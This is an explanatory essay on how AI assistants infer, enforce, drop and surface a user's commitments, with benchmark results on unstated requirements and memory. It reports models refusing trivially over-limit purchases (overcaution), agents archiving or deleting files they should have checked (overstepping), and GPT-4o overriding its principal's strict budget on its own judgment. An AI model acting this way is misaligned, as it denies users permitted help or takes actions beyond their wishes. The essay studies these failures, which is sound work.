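| Required margin | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly excluded | Total loss if a missed commitment costs €400 | Total loss if it costs €40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 2 | €2,510 | €350 |
| 45 minutes | 1 | 12 | €1,060 | €700 |

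The longer margin is better when a missed commitment costs €400, and the shorter one is better when it costs €40. An assistant should therefore vary the margin by commitment, using a longer one for the school run than for coffee with a friend.

Wrongly excluding an option is also harder to notice than wrongly allowing one. If the assistant books a train that makes Ana late for her daughter, she will complain. If it excludes a cheaper train that would have got her there in time, she may never learn that it existed. A developer who adjusted the filter only in response to complaints would probably keep making it stricter. To find the wrongly excluded options, the developer would have to check a sample of the rejected options by hand.

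Some quick checks can wrongly admit an option but never wrongly exclude one. Path consistency, a method described by Dechter and colleagues, is such a check because it looks at three moments at a time and removes only times that no complete schedule could use. Suppose Ana has to make four one-hour calls, which can start only at 13:00, 14:00 or 15:00. Any three calls fit, so the method finds no problem, even though the four can't all fit. In preliminary experiments with random problems of five to seven moments, the method always left exactly the times that were possible. An assistant could use a check like this to shorten a long list of options, then run a full check on those that remain.

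### When other people also rule out options

Ben has plans too, and he or his assistant may be ruling out options at the same time. In *Thinking before Acting*, Roy (2008) uses game theory to study this situation, where the outcome depends on what everyone chooses. In Roy's model, each person intends certain outcomes and discards any choice that can't lead to one of them, which Roy calls "cleaning" the game.

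Suppose Ana and Ben can each take an early or a late train and haven't yet agreed on one. Ana intends that they both go early. Ben intends to go early alone and rehearse, with Ana following later. Going late can't give either of them what they intend, so both rule it out. But now Ana will certainly be on the early train, so Ben can't travel alone, and none of his options leads to an outcome he intends, even though both of them filtered correctly.

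Roy shows that this can't happen under a more generous rule, as long as each person intends at least one initially possible outcome. Under this rule, a person keeps any choice that could lead to an outcome someone in the game intends. Ana would keep the late train because it could give Ben what he wants, and they could then discuss it. Two assistants arranging a joint trip could sensibly start with this rule, but it would be a poor rule for the school run, since Ana's assistant shouldn't keep train B just because Ben would like her company on it.

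Both of Roy's rules keep a choice if even one possible outcome is good enough. Train B would pass if there were any chance of a neighbour collecting Ana's daughter. Roy mentions that a more careful person might keep only choices that work out in most cases, but doesn't explore the idea. The 5% risk limit is a much stricter version of that idea.

### Small purchases that add up

A principal can exceed her budget even if every purchase passes the filter. If Ana took 12 taxi rides at €16 each, every ride would be far below the €180 limit, but the total would be €192. The train check caught the combination of X and A because it covered both tickets together. It wouldn't catch taxi rides on 12 different days unless the assistant kept a record of them.

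In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum argues that a person can be irrational over a whole period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, someone writing a book can take any one afternoon off and still finish it, but she won't finish if she takes every afternoon off. If Tenenbaum is right, an assistant can't protect a long-term project like this by checking each choice separately, however accurate the checks are.

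For a budget with a definite limit, the remedy is a running total. The assistant approves a purchase only if

spent + reserved + price ≤ limit

The reserved amount is for what the principal has committed to but hasn't paid for yet. Before the assistant books Ana's outbound train, it should reserve €95 for train A, the only return that gets her to the school. That leaves €85 for the outbound train, so Y passes and X fails. After the assistant books Y and A, Ana has €15 left, so the running total rules out even the first €16 taxi.

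Splitting the €180 equally, with €90 for each direction, would be simpler but gives the wrong answer for both tickets. It would allow X, which costs exactly €90, and rule out A, which costs €95. *HiMAP-Travel* reports the same problem with equal daily allowances, because the first and last days of a trip typically use 40–50% of the budget.

The assistant can keep a running total of hours as well as money. Suppose Ana has 30 free hours before the end of the month and needs 20 of them to write a proposal. She can accept ten one-hour meetings, but an 11th would leave her only 19 hours. An assistant that checked only for calendar overlaps would accept the 11th meeting, because it would still find an empty hour.

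A running total keeps Ana within her limit, but it gives priority to whatever she buys first. If she spends most of her travel money on taxis in the first week, the assistant will rule out a more important train journey in the third. Reserving money for trips she has already decided on prevents some of this, but it doesn't help with unexpected trips.

Vague commitments are harder to check. If Ana has resolved to take fewer taxis, no particular ride breaks the resolution, so the assistant has no limit to enter in the formula. It could ask her for a number, such as four rides a month. The fifth ride would be hardly any worse than the fourth, and blocking it may sometimes be a mistake, but without a number the assistant will never have a reason to block a ride.

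Small risks add up in the same way. If Ana made this trip on 30 Thursdays a year, with a 3% risk of missing the pick-up each time, her daughter would be left waiting about once a year on average, even though every trip passed the 5% limit. If Ana wanted this to happen no more than once every two years, the assistant could add up the risks, and the 17th trip of the year would push the total over that limit.

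## When to bring an excluded option back to the principal

Ana has confirmed that she collects her daughter at 17:30, so her assistant was right to rule out train B, which would have saved her €55. But people do rearrange school runs when they have a good reason, and Ana can't judge whether saving €55 is one if she never hears about the train. The assistant therefore needs a rule for deciding which excluded options to mention.

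### Caution and boldness

In the 1988 design, an excluded option that triggers the override goes on to deliberation, where the agent may still decide to keep its plan. Bratman and colleagues call an agent "cautious" when it stops to reconsider and "bold" when it carries on. Cariani dislikes the word "bold", because changing one's plans often might seem bolder, and calls agents that never reconsider "stubborn".

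Reconsidering a plan is only sometimes worth the time, as two versions of the story of Rosie, the repair robot, show. In both, Rosie arrives with a new picture tube, planning to replace the old one. In the first, Rosie finds that the display's contrast is turned off. Turning it up costs far less than a new tube, so it is worth stopping to reconsider. In the second, Rosie finds that the old tube can be repaired. Comparing repair with replacement is complicated, and although Rosie correctly concludes that repair is slightly better, the comparison takes more time than the improvement is worth. Rosie should have fitted the new tube and gone on to the next job.

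Bratman and colleagues classify the possible situations in a table and give a version of Rosie's story for each way an option can clash with the plan. Put together, they look like this:

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Would reconsidering change the plan? | Was Rosie's choice right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Yes | Yes | Yes, the new fix is much cheaper |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | Yes | No, the comparison took too long |
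| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | No | No, the comparison changed nothing |
| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | No | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | Yes | No, Rosie missed a worthwhile improvement |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing would hold up important work | No | Yes | Yes |

A designer can't avoid all three kinds of mistake, because making the override harder to trigger means Rosie wastes less time deliberating but misses more improvements. If tubes are expensive, it makes sense for Rosie to reconsider whenever a cheaper fix turns up, even though this will sometimes waste time. If the tubes are all much alike, Rosie should ignore spares and accept that one of them will occasionally be better.

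Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. The second adjustment is harder, because an agent that never compares an option with its plan usually doesn't find out what it missed.

### A test that costs little

The 1988 article doesn't specify what the override's conditions should be. The score threshold in Tileworld was one answer, but it applies only to holes. Cariani considers a general version, in which an excluded option triggers the override if

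desirability(option) − desirability(current plan) > τ

where τ is a threshold. Unlike a comparison of scores, this can take account of the agent's aim, such as reaching a certain total as soon as possible.

The comparison's serious fault is that it requires working out how desirable an option is overall. That is the main work of deliberation, so the test would take almost as much effort as the process it is meant to avoid. A minor fault is that a gap of 20 points of desirability means nothing without a scale, but a designer can fix this by setting the threshold for a particular scale.

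Another approach, called metareasoning, treats deliberating as an action with its own estimated value, which the agent compares with the value of carrying on. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge use a model of this type to let an agent choose its reconsideration policy while it is running, so the designer doesn't have to fix it in advance.

Cariani criticizes the later rule from Schut and colleagues, which compares the agent's distance from its hole with a figure based on the number of new holes. Cariani doubts that this is reasoning about reasoning, since the agent only runs a simple test on its surroundings. In a looser sense, every decision about whether to reconsider is metareasoning, but then the label doesn't help a designer make that decision. This is a fair objection to calling the rule metareasoning, but it doesn't show that the rule works badly.

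Cariani's own proposal breaks desirability down into "determinants", which are the separate factors that make an option more or less attractive, and uses only those that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. An excluded option o triggers the override if, for at least one such factor d,

d(o) − d(current answer) > τ(d)

Each factor has its own threshold. The "current answer" is the one the agent has already settled on for the question that o would answer. Trains A and B both answer the question of how Ana gets home, so the assistant compares B with A, not with her hotel booking for next month. If the agent has not settled on an answer, the override leaves the option excluded, and the agent answers the question through ordinary deliberation when it comes up.

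With a threshold of €50 for fares, train B triggers the override because it is €55 cheaper. So does a €9 overnight coach, which is €86 cheaper but gets Ana home the next morning. This does little harm when an agent is planning for itself, because it can quickly reject the coach, but an assistant's message about the coach would annoy Ana.

An assistant can compare 50 trains in seconds, so the effort of deliberating, which is Cariani's main reason for rejecting desirability comparisons, hardly matters for it. But it doesn't know how much Ana cares about each factor. Cariani mentions that an agent could run the override on a rough model of its own preferences and keep the preferences themselves for deliberation. An assistant has to use a rough model of Ana's preferences, because it has nothing more exact.

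The restriction to a single question can also stop a valuable option from triggering the override. Suppose the client offers Ana a paid session in Lyon on Thursday afternoon, worth €2,000, which would make her miss the pick-up. If the assistant has recorded train A only as an answer to "which train home?", the session doesn't trigger the override because it isn't an answer to that question. The assistant would do better to compare each excluded option with whatever the principal would have to give up for it.

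### The interruption rule

Unlike the agent in the 1988 design, an assistant can't reopen the plan on its own. It can only tell Ana about the option, and it treats the school run as fixed until she answers. If she doesn't answer, the assistant books train A.

Telling her takes some of her attention, which the earlier calculation about asking put at €3. Let r be the chance that she would reopen the matter and take the option, and let G be what she would gain after paying for any replacement, such as a babysitter. The assistant should raise the option if

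r × G > €3

Train B would save Ana only €55, even if a neighbour collected her daughter for free. If there is a 2% chance that she would rearrange the school run for that, mentioning the train is worth €1.10 on average, so the assistant should not raise it. If there is a 10% chance that she would rearrange it for the €2,000 session, mentioning the session is worth about €200, so the assistant should tell her straight away.

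The assistant has to guess both probabilities, but the session would be worth mentioning at any chance above 0.15%. Train B is closer to its threshold. If its true chance were 6%, the assistant should have mentioned it, and the assistant would need well over 100 of Ana's answers to tell 6% from 2% reliably. But at 6%, not mentioning Train B costs her only 30 cents on average.

A small saving can be worth raising if it recurs. If Ana went to Lyon on 30 Thursdays a year and the later train were always €55 cheaper, she would save €1,650. Even a 2% chance of saving that much is worth €33, so the assistant should ask once whether someone else could do the pick-up on days when she is in Lyon, instead of asking about a particular train 30 times. If she says no, the assistant should record the answer and not raise the subject again until something relevant changes.

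Ana can't release herself from a promise, so r also depends on whether Ben would agree to release her. Suppose the assistant finds a cheaper outbound train than Ben's. If there is a 40% chance that she would be willing to ask him and a 50% chance that he would agree, r is 20%, and the saving has to exceed €15. This calculation leaves out the effect on Ben of learning that she would rather save €20 than travel with him.

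The assistant also has to consider where its figure for G comes from. It calculates a fare saving itself, but the client's message is its only evidence that the session is worth €2,000. If the assistant passes on any excluded option with a large enough gain, other people have a reason to promise large gains. It should therefore check who sent the offer before passing it on.

Bratman discusses whether it is ever right to stick to a rule like this when breaking it would clearly be better. People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider. They rely on habits, and he thinks such a habit is reasonable if it serves a person's desires well enough over time. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had argued that following a useful rule when it obviously does harm is "superstitious rule-worship", and the same complaint could apply to habits. Bratman answers that when it is obvious to a person that reconsidering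 is worth the trouble, she has to reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment.

He conjectures that designers of artificial agents can leave out this exception, choose whichever strategy works best in the long run, and accept that it will sometimes produce an obviously worse result. This seems right for Rosie. It is less convincing for an assistant, because its principal is the sort of reflective person Smart had in mind. Ana would not accept "the rule works well on average" as a reason for never hearing about the session. The interruption rule mostly avoids this problem, because a more valuable option needs a smaller chance of acceptance to be worth raising.

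### Limits that an option only just exceeds

Some excluded options break a commitment by so little that most people would ignore the breach. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested how people and language models treat such cases. In one of their ten scenarios, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs $10.01. Of the people who saw this version, 92.3% bought the flour, while the models almost always refused.

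Each scenario had six versions, with breaches of different sizes, and 303 people in the United States answered one version of each. Their answers depended on the size of the breach. When a pizza chain delivered only within ten miles, 90.6% refused an order from 15 miles beyond the limit, but 59.6% accepted one from a hundredth of a mile beyond it. The 13 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, mostly refused regardless of the breach's size. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions. Google's models, which were the most flexible, did so in 48.

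Telling GPT-4o to reason as a consequentialist, or according to duties or virtues, made little difference. It used each theory to justify refusing. Training worked better. The average gap between GPT-4o's refusal rate and people's was 42.6 percentage points before training, 29.3 after training on people's yes-or-no answers, and 15.9 after training on 50 answers with explanations. Models trained with explanations on one scenario also came closer to people on others, which suggests that they had learned something more general than how to handle one scenario. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, though, yes-or-no answers worked slightly better than answers with explanations.

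These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be less rigid. The study also allowed only yes-or-no answers, so one GPT-4o response counted as a refusal even though it recommended telling the friend about the price, as a considerate shopper with a phone might. The participants imagined themselves as the shopper, and nobody asked the friends whether they minded.

An assistant can use the result if it considers who set the limit. Suppose the fares rise by €16 and the only pair of trains that meets Ana's other commitments now costs €181. Even one euro over the limit is too much if she has no more money, and perhaps also if her employer set it. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that rigidity may be better when an exception has legal consequences or affects many other people.

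If Ana set the limit herself, a question could bother her more than going over it. Suppose 7.7% of principals would object to the extra euro, the same share as refused the flour, and being asked bothers them as much as losing €3. Asking is then worthwhile only if an unwanted overspend would bother those who object more than losing about €39, which is hard to believe of a single euro. The assistant should buy the tickets and tell her. This still respects her commitment, because people who set themselves a round number for a month's travel rarely mean it to the last cent.

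She can remove the doubt by saying how much slack the assistant has, for example €5 a month. The slack should apply to the budget as a whole, because if the assistant allowed itself an extra euro on every purchase, the exceptions would add up as the taxi rides did.

Training a model is expensive, and Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried to get a similar effect from a prompt. Khan tells the model to separate the user's aim from the rule, classify the rule as a "hard constraint" or a "soft guideline", and compare the results of keeping and breaking it. GPT-4o's decisions matched the expected answer in 16 of 20 scenarios without the prompt, 15 when it was only asked to think step by step, and 19 with Khan's prompt. Khan chose the expected answers, and 20 scenarios are too few to show much.

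Without the prompt, GPT-4o refused to buy a new employee a $1,501.50 laptop on a $1,500 budget. With it, the model described the budget as strict, classified it as a soft guideline anyway, and bought the laptop. It reclassified its principal's limit based only on its own view of what was reasonable, though most managers would probably be grateful. The one mismatch with the expected answers came when the model refused to disable a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance because it classified the rule against disabling safety devices as a hard constraint. Ana's assistant would have a better basis for such decisions if it had recorded who set each limit and why.

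### How a commitment ends

An assistant that never dropped a commitment would eventually rule out every option, so it also has to know when a commitment is over. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in *Practical Reasoning Agents*, quote a story by Cohen and Levesque about Willie, a household robot. Willie agrees to fetch a beer, then decides to do something else. Its owner sends it back to the manufacturer, who makes it more committed. The next time, the owner says "Never mind", but Willie brings the beer anyway. It is repaired again. Willie is now specified to drop commitments that are fulfilled or impossible, so it fetches the last beer in the house and deliberately smashes the bottle to make the commitment impossible to fulfil.

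Ana's assistant would repeat the last mistake if it bought a non-refundable ticket for train B, concluded that she could no longer reach the school by 17:30, and deleted the school run. It should never treat a commitment as ended just because Ana can't keep it. If a strike stops every train, her daughter will still be waiting, so the assistant has to tell Ana while she can still phone someone.

The simplest way for a commitment to end is to be completed, but the assistant has to look for the right event. Ana's school run this Thursday is complete when somebody has collected her daughter, not when the assistant buys the ticket or the clock reaches 17:30. If nobody has come by 17:30, the commitment becomes more urgent.

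A commitment expires on a set date rather than because of an event. Ana's travel budget expires at the end of the month whether or not she has spent it, and the weekly school run stops when term ends. An assistant can store the expiry date with the commitment. A deadline is different because missing it doesn't free Ana from doing the task.

Willie failed to recognise a cancellation. Ana can cancel her own plans and policies at any time without giving the assistant a reason, but it may be unclear what she has cancelled. If she writes "forget the school run this week", the assistant should keep next Thursday's. Wooldridge and colleagues use the term "single-minded" commitment for keeping a goal until it seems achieved or impossible. That rule doesn't cover a principal who changes her mind, so an assistant needs a separate rule for cancellation.

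Only Ben can release Ana from her promise, but the assistant can reasonably accept her word that he has. It shouldn't treat his silence as consent or write to him on its own initiative to ask, because the request would look as if it came from Ana.

When a commitment ends, the assistant has to update the rest of the plan. Cariani separates when to reconsider an intention from how to revise the others afterwards. Someone who gives up a trip to a Broadway musical for a concert near home no longer needs the hotel in New York. If Ana cancelled Lyon, the assistant could free the money it had reserved for train A, but she would still have to tell Ben. If the assistant excluded an outbound train only because of Ana's promise to Ben, that train becomes available again when he releases her from it. The assistant should therefore record why it excluded each option and check the list again whenever a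 reason no longer applies.

### Choices that the principal never sees

A principal may never hear about an excluded train, so she can't easily tell whether the filter reflects her commitments or the assistant's errors. A company could also use the same mechanism to hide competitors' fares. The interruption rule doesn't resolve this objection, because the assistant applies the rule using its own estimates and Ana doesn't see the options that fall below its threshold.

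The assistant could keep a log that lists each excluded option, the commitment it would have broken and what it would have saved. Bratman and colleagues note that when an agent ignores an incompatible option, its designer or another observer may still be able to work out whether deliberation would have changed the plan. With the log, Ana can be that observer and see that the school run ruled out train B, which would have saved €55.

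Few people will read such a log closely. If the assistant excludes 100 options in a month, five of them wrongly, and Ana looks at ten at random, she has only about a 42% chance of seeing a mistake. It would help to list the most expensive exclusions first and to show how much each commitment cost her that month. If she learned that a supposed dislike of early trains had cost her €300 since spring, she would probably correct it.

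A log also comes too late to change the trip, since she usually reads it after the train has left. It works well for checking the filter, but to give her back a particular choice, the assistant has to show the exclusion at the time of booking. It can add one line saying that cheaper trains arrive after the pick-up, which takes her less time than a question because she can ignore it. Because a log of every commitment is a detailed account of her private life, the assistant should keep it where only she can see it.

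### Commitments that outlast their reasons

The filter can also produce the evidence that seems to justify it. Suppose Ana had never confirmed the school run, and the assistant had acted on its estimate of 91% and booked early trains for the next four Thursdays. She would have got home on time, and if the assistant had counted those weeks like the first eight, its estimate would have risen to 98%. But the early trains would have got her home on time whether or not she had the school run, so those four weeks would not be evidence of it. An assistant that makes this mistake becomes more certain of a commitment the longer it enforces it, even if the commitment ended long ago or never existed.

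The assistant should therefore learn only from choices Ana made when she could see the excluded options. This stops its confidence from rising without reason, but doesn't lower it when her life changes. For example, her daughter may start walking home alone, and the assistant couldn't learn this from a record of early trains.

Expiry dates are a partial remedy. If 5% of inferred commitments lapse each month, only about 54% are still in force after a year, and an assistant that never reviewed them would still be ruling out options based on the other 46%. It could let each inferred commitment expire after perhaps three months unless new evidence supported it. This works for minor things such as an apparent dislike of early trains, where the worst result is a booking that Ana has to change.

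Dropping a school run automatically would be reckless. On those figures, the duty would more likely than not still exist after a year, and a child would be left waiting. For commitments like this, the assistant should ask Ana whether the commitment still holds and keep it in force until Ana replies. It can choose to ask when the answer is likely to have changed, such as at the start of a school year.

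Some resistance to change is useful because other people rely on what Ana has promised or decided. There is much less reason to preserve an inferred commitment, since nobody relies on a pattern that her assistant found in her calendar.

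## Testing assistants on unstated and earlier commitments

An assistant that always booked Ana's earliest train home would never make her miss the school run. A test that counted only missed pick-ups would give it a perfect score, even though it wasted €55 whenever someone else was collecting her daughter. Many published tests check for only one of these mistakes, so a high score may just mean the assistant is very cautious or very careless.

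### What a fair test needs

To test whether an assistant respects the school run, the tester must first make it discoverable, for example by putting a weekly entry in Ana's calendar and giving the assistant access. Otherwise the assistant can only guess. The request must not mention the school, because following an explicit instruction doesn't show that an assistant can find an unstated commitment. The test also needs a tempting option that breaks the commitment, because every assistant would pass if train A were the only one on the timetable. Train B is tempting because it is much cheaper than train A.

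The test also needs a control case, where the commitment is absent and the assistant should take the cheap option. The tester can keep the same request, calendar and trains but add a message in which a neighbour agrees to collect Ana's daughter that Thursday. It makes sense to score the two cases as a pair, because an assistant that always books A, or always books B, gets one case in each pair right but never both. An assistant that picks at random gets, on average, half the cases right but only a quarter of the pairs.

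*Keep It InMind* (2026) uses 125 tasks, mostly about health and safety, to test whether an agent connects something it remembers with a new request. It has no controls, and according to its limitations section, an agent could learn to warn users too often and still score well because the scoring doesn't penalize over-eagerness.

The tester also has to decide whether the assistant may ask questions. Without them, it will fail some cases that one question would have settled. But if it may ask freely, it can avoid both mistakes by asking Ana about everything, so the tester needs to score the number of questions separately.

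### Commitments hidden in a simulated phone

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests with requirements that the user hadn't stated. Each scenario takes place on a simulated iPhone. The agent gets a short request and a list of apps and settings with the actions it can take in each, but it has to look inside them to learn what they contain. One language model simulates the phone and returns the results that the scenario file specifies. Another checks the agent's actions and the phone's final state against a list of conditions, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

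In one scenario, a user asks for help with captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on captions on the iPhone without checking where the sound was playing. It was going to an Apple TV in Room 204, which has its own caption settings. Agents made this kind of mistake in 73% of the scenarios that involved sending sound or video to another device.

The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. It met 72.7% of the conditions in the average scenario, so it often did most of what the user needed. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an agent met only some of the conditions although it could have found the information it needed. The agent had often acted without looking at calendars, current settings or connected devices. In a task about archiving old documents, 68% of agents didn't check each file's review status, so they archived files awaiting legal review.

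Giving models more time to reason changed their scores by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points. This isn't surprising, since an agent that hasn't opened Ana's calendar can't find out about her appointment by reasoning longer about the request.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model did badly on it and at least one passed it completely, so the best model's 48.3% can't be read as its success rate on ordinary requests. Suppose that every model can handle 90 out of 100 everyday requests, and the best model fails five of the other ten. It would score 50% on a test made up of those ten, although it failed only 5% of the original requests. The agents also couldn't ask questions, which suits tasks that run in the background but makes the test harder than Ana's case, where the assistant can message her.

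An agent can fail some scenarios by being too cautious. Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* leaderboard, which reports later results on the same 205 scenarios, describes a user who wants to delete old interview recordings to free up space. Four of the six recordings are older than the 90-day limit, but two of those four are attached to unfinished reminders. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, which passed only 30.2% of the scenarios, checked the reminders and deleted the two that the user no longer needed. An agent that deleted nothing would presumably have failed too. But every scenario has a hidden requirement, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent infers a requirement that doesn't exist.

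Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score on Labelbox's leaderboard, 53.2%. Two later models scored lower, Claude Opus 4.7 at 45.9% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 43.9%, but each score has a margin of error of nearly seven points, so the order is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7 also took about one step fewer per scenario than Claude Opus 4.6, so it may have explored less. Taking more steps isn't enough to score well, though, because Gemini 3 Flash took the most steps and didn't get the highest score. The leaderboard has no results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or anything newer, so it doesn't show how well current assistants find unstated requirements.

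Shopping tests show a similar gap between stated and unstated requirements. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), which has 662 usable tasks, GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the shopper's request, 69.8% of those that appeared only in a description of the shopper, and 70.9% of those it could learn only by asking. GPT-5.4 asked a question in every task, but almost always at the start, before it had seen enough products to know what to ask. Other models searched first and asked in only 10–20% of tasks.

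### Commitments from earlier conversations

Ana may have mentioned her €180 limit to the assistant two weeks ago, in a conversation about something else. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use such information when they act. It has 400 tasks built from 2,029 conversations. In each task, the agent must fill in the details of a software command, such as a flight booking, and some of those details appear only in earlier conversations. The researchers removed any task that a model could complete without the conversations. Experts checked a sample of 200 tasks and agreed that 91.3% depended on memory.

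The researchers told the agent which command to use, so it only had to fill in the details. Even so, the best of seven memory systems scored 35.9 out of 100 on the main measure, F1, which combines the share of the agent's details that were right with the share of the required details that it supplied.

Most of the difficulty was in finding the right memories. In a separate comparison, agents using the best standard search method scored about 31, while agents given exactly the right memories scored about 54. One system, A-Mem, also scored higher when the information was in the first quarter of the history (about 36) than when it was in the second (about 25).

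These tasks are easier than Ana's in one way, because the requests contain phrases such as "use my previous preference", from which the agent can tell that there is something to look for. Her request for a train home contains no such hint. On the other hand, the researchers used only Qwen2.5 models, which were already old when the benchmark appeared in January 2026.

*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in newer models. The researchers tested 20 models on 61,210 questions about long series of conversations between a user and an agent. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 96.3% of the questions correctly when the researchers supplied the relevant memories, but 70.4% when it had to save, update and find the memories itself. Kimi K3 scored highest in this harder condition, at 74.9%, and the four proprietary models averaged 57.4%.

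The models lost much of the information at the first step. GPT-5.6 Sol saved only 13% of the items that annotators thought worth keeping from each conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved the most, 24%, but refused to answer 42% of the questions. An assistant doesn't need to save everything the annotators chose, but it can't rule out trains that conflict with a school run it never saved. These results also help a developer decide what to fix. If an assistant books the right train when the tester gives it the commitment, improving its reasoning about trains won't help much.

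### Remembering a rule and still breaking it

An assistant can also recall a commitment correctly and still fail to follow it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave models a lasting rule at the start of a conversation, such as a length limit or a required format. After related questions that didn't repeat the rule, they checked whether the model's answer still followed it. They also asked the model to state the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, so that this reminder couldn't affect the answer they were scoring.

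Seven models each faced 125 checks after 3 to 12 turns of conversation. Their scores ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and five of the seven scored above 94%. In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could still state the rule it had just broken. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was almost as high among the other models, at 27 of 32.

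The models followed rules slightly less reliably in longer conversations. After 50 turns, six of them, excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed rules about numbers, formats and logic in 90.3% of checks. Whenever they broke a rule, they could still state it. Numerical rules were the hardest. The models followed them in 79.2% of checks, and in all five failures they had miscounted something in the answer. This is another reason to have an ordinary program add up Ana's fares.

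Zhu and Yuan also report results for each type of rule, but these are hard to rely on because they average 89% for GPT-5.4 mini, while its overall score on the same checks is 98.4%. The gap between stating a rule and following it doesn't depend on the results by rule type.

This result matters for testing because an assistant that remembers a commitment may still not act on it. If Ana asks her assistant whether it remembers that she has to be at the school by 17:30, and it says yes, she still knows very little about which train it will book.

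One remedy is to remind the model of the rule before each answer. This helped when the rule never changed, but when the user had changed or withdrawn it, the reminder caused the opposite mistake of enforcing an outdated rule. In 35 such cases, models that received the old reminder made this mistake 74.3% of the time. When the researchers updated the reminder, the rate fell to zero. If Ana's assistant kept reminding itself of a school run that a neighbour had taken over, it would probably keep ruling out train B.

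### New requests that clash with old ones

Sometimes the principal's own requests clash. On Monday, Ana might ask the assistant to make sure she is back for Thursday's school run, then on Wednesday ask it to reserve a table in Lyon for Thursday evening. She may have made other arrangements for her daughter or forgotten, so the assistant should ask before booking the table.

*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) tested whether models notice when a user's latest request conflicts with what the user said earlier. In one example, a user wants a trip for his wife and children that avoids crowded places, and later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. When 16 models simply replied to the latest message, they usually did what it asked. They pointed out 19.8% of the conflicts on average, and the best two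 pointed out 31.7%.

This first test had no controls, so a model that objected to every message would have scored 100%. In a second test, the researchers mixed the conflicts with ordinary messages and messages in which the user openly changed a requirement, then asked the models to classify each one. The models identified 25% of the conflicts on average, and the best, Kimi K2.6, identified 53.3%. Telling the models to look for conflicts therefore helped most of them only a little.

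Some of the missed conflicts may not have been conflicts. The parents in the example could hire a babysitter and go to the jazz show without the children. If the judge counts silence as a mistake in cases like this, it rewards the kind of check-in that Anthropic calls annoying in its guidance. The results are still low enough to suggest that models often miss real conflicts.

Wang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,487 artificial examples. It did better at this task than Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model. An assistant could use a small model like this to compare each new request with earlier ones, and leave the rest of the work to a larger model.

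### Preferences applied where they do not belong

Assistants with good memories can also rule out too many options. *PersEvalBench* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. The assistant can infer a commitment the user never made, as when it assumes a tight budget for a child's birthday because the parent once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas, even though the parent has said that money is no concern. It can also treat a preference as a commitment. One user with severe social anxiety needs private one-to-one appointments and prefers female practitioners "if possible", but when she urgently needs a dermatologist, the assistant makes the practitioner's sex its main filter.

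*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses paired cases to measure both kinds of error. Each of its 1,227 pairs puts the same remembered preference and the same request in two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation he has plenty of credit on his wristband, and in the other he has only enough for coffee from the self-service urn.

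The researchers first had eight models choose among four replies. The first two columns of the table show how often each model failed to use a preference that applied and how often it used one that didn't. In a second test, the models wrote their own replies, and the last column shows how often both replies in a pair were right.

| Model | Ignored a preference that applied | Used a preference that didn't apply | Both written replies right |
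|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.8% | 14.7% | 17.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 24.0% | 18.3% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 28.4% | 20.3% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.1% | 22.9% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.6% | 23.0% | 13.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24.9% | 57.4% | 3.6% |

Grok 4.6 used preferences that didn't apply about three times as often as GLM-5.3, though the two models ignored applicable preferences equally often. A test that counted only ignored preferences would have scored them the same.

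All eight models did much worse when they wrote their own replies, using the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. When the user was short of credit, Claude Opus 5 chose the ordinary drip coffee from the list, but in its own reply it told him to skip the urn and go to another shop later. Lu and colleagues suggest that the list may help by showing the model that it can set the preference aside. An assistant could therefore do well at choosing a train from a timetable, which is more like picking from the list, but badly at writing a whole itinerary, which is more like writing its own reply.

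A stricter prompt, which told models that a preference can be true without being applicable, raised the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra got both written replies right from 17.9% to 26.8%. The researchers left out replies that covered both situations, such as recommending one drink if the user was alone and another if he had company. Leaving them out is reasonable for judging a decision, but a user might have been happy with such a reply.

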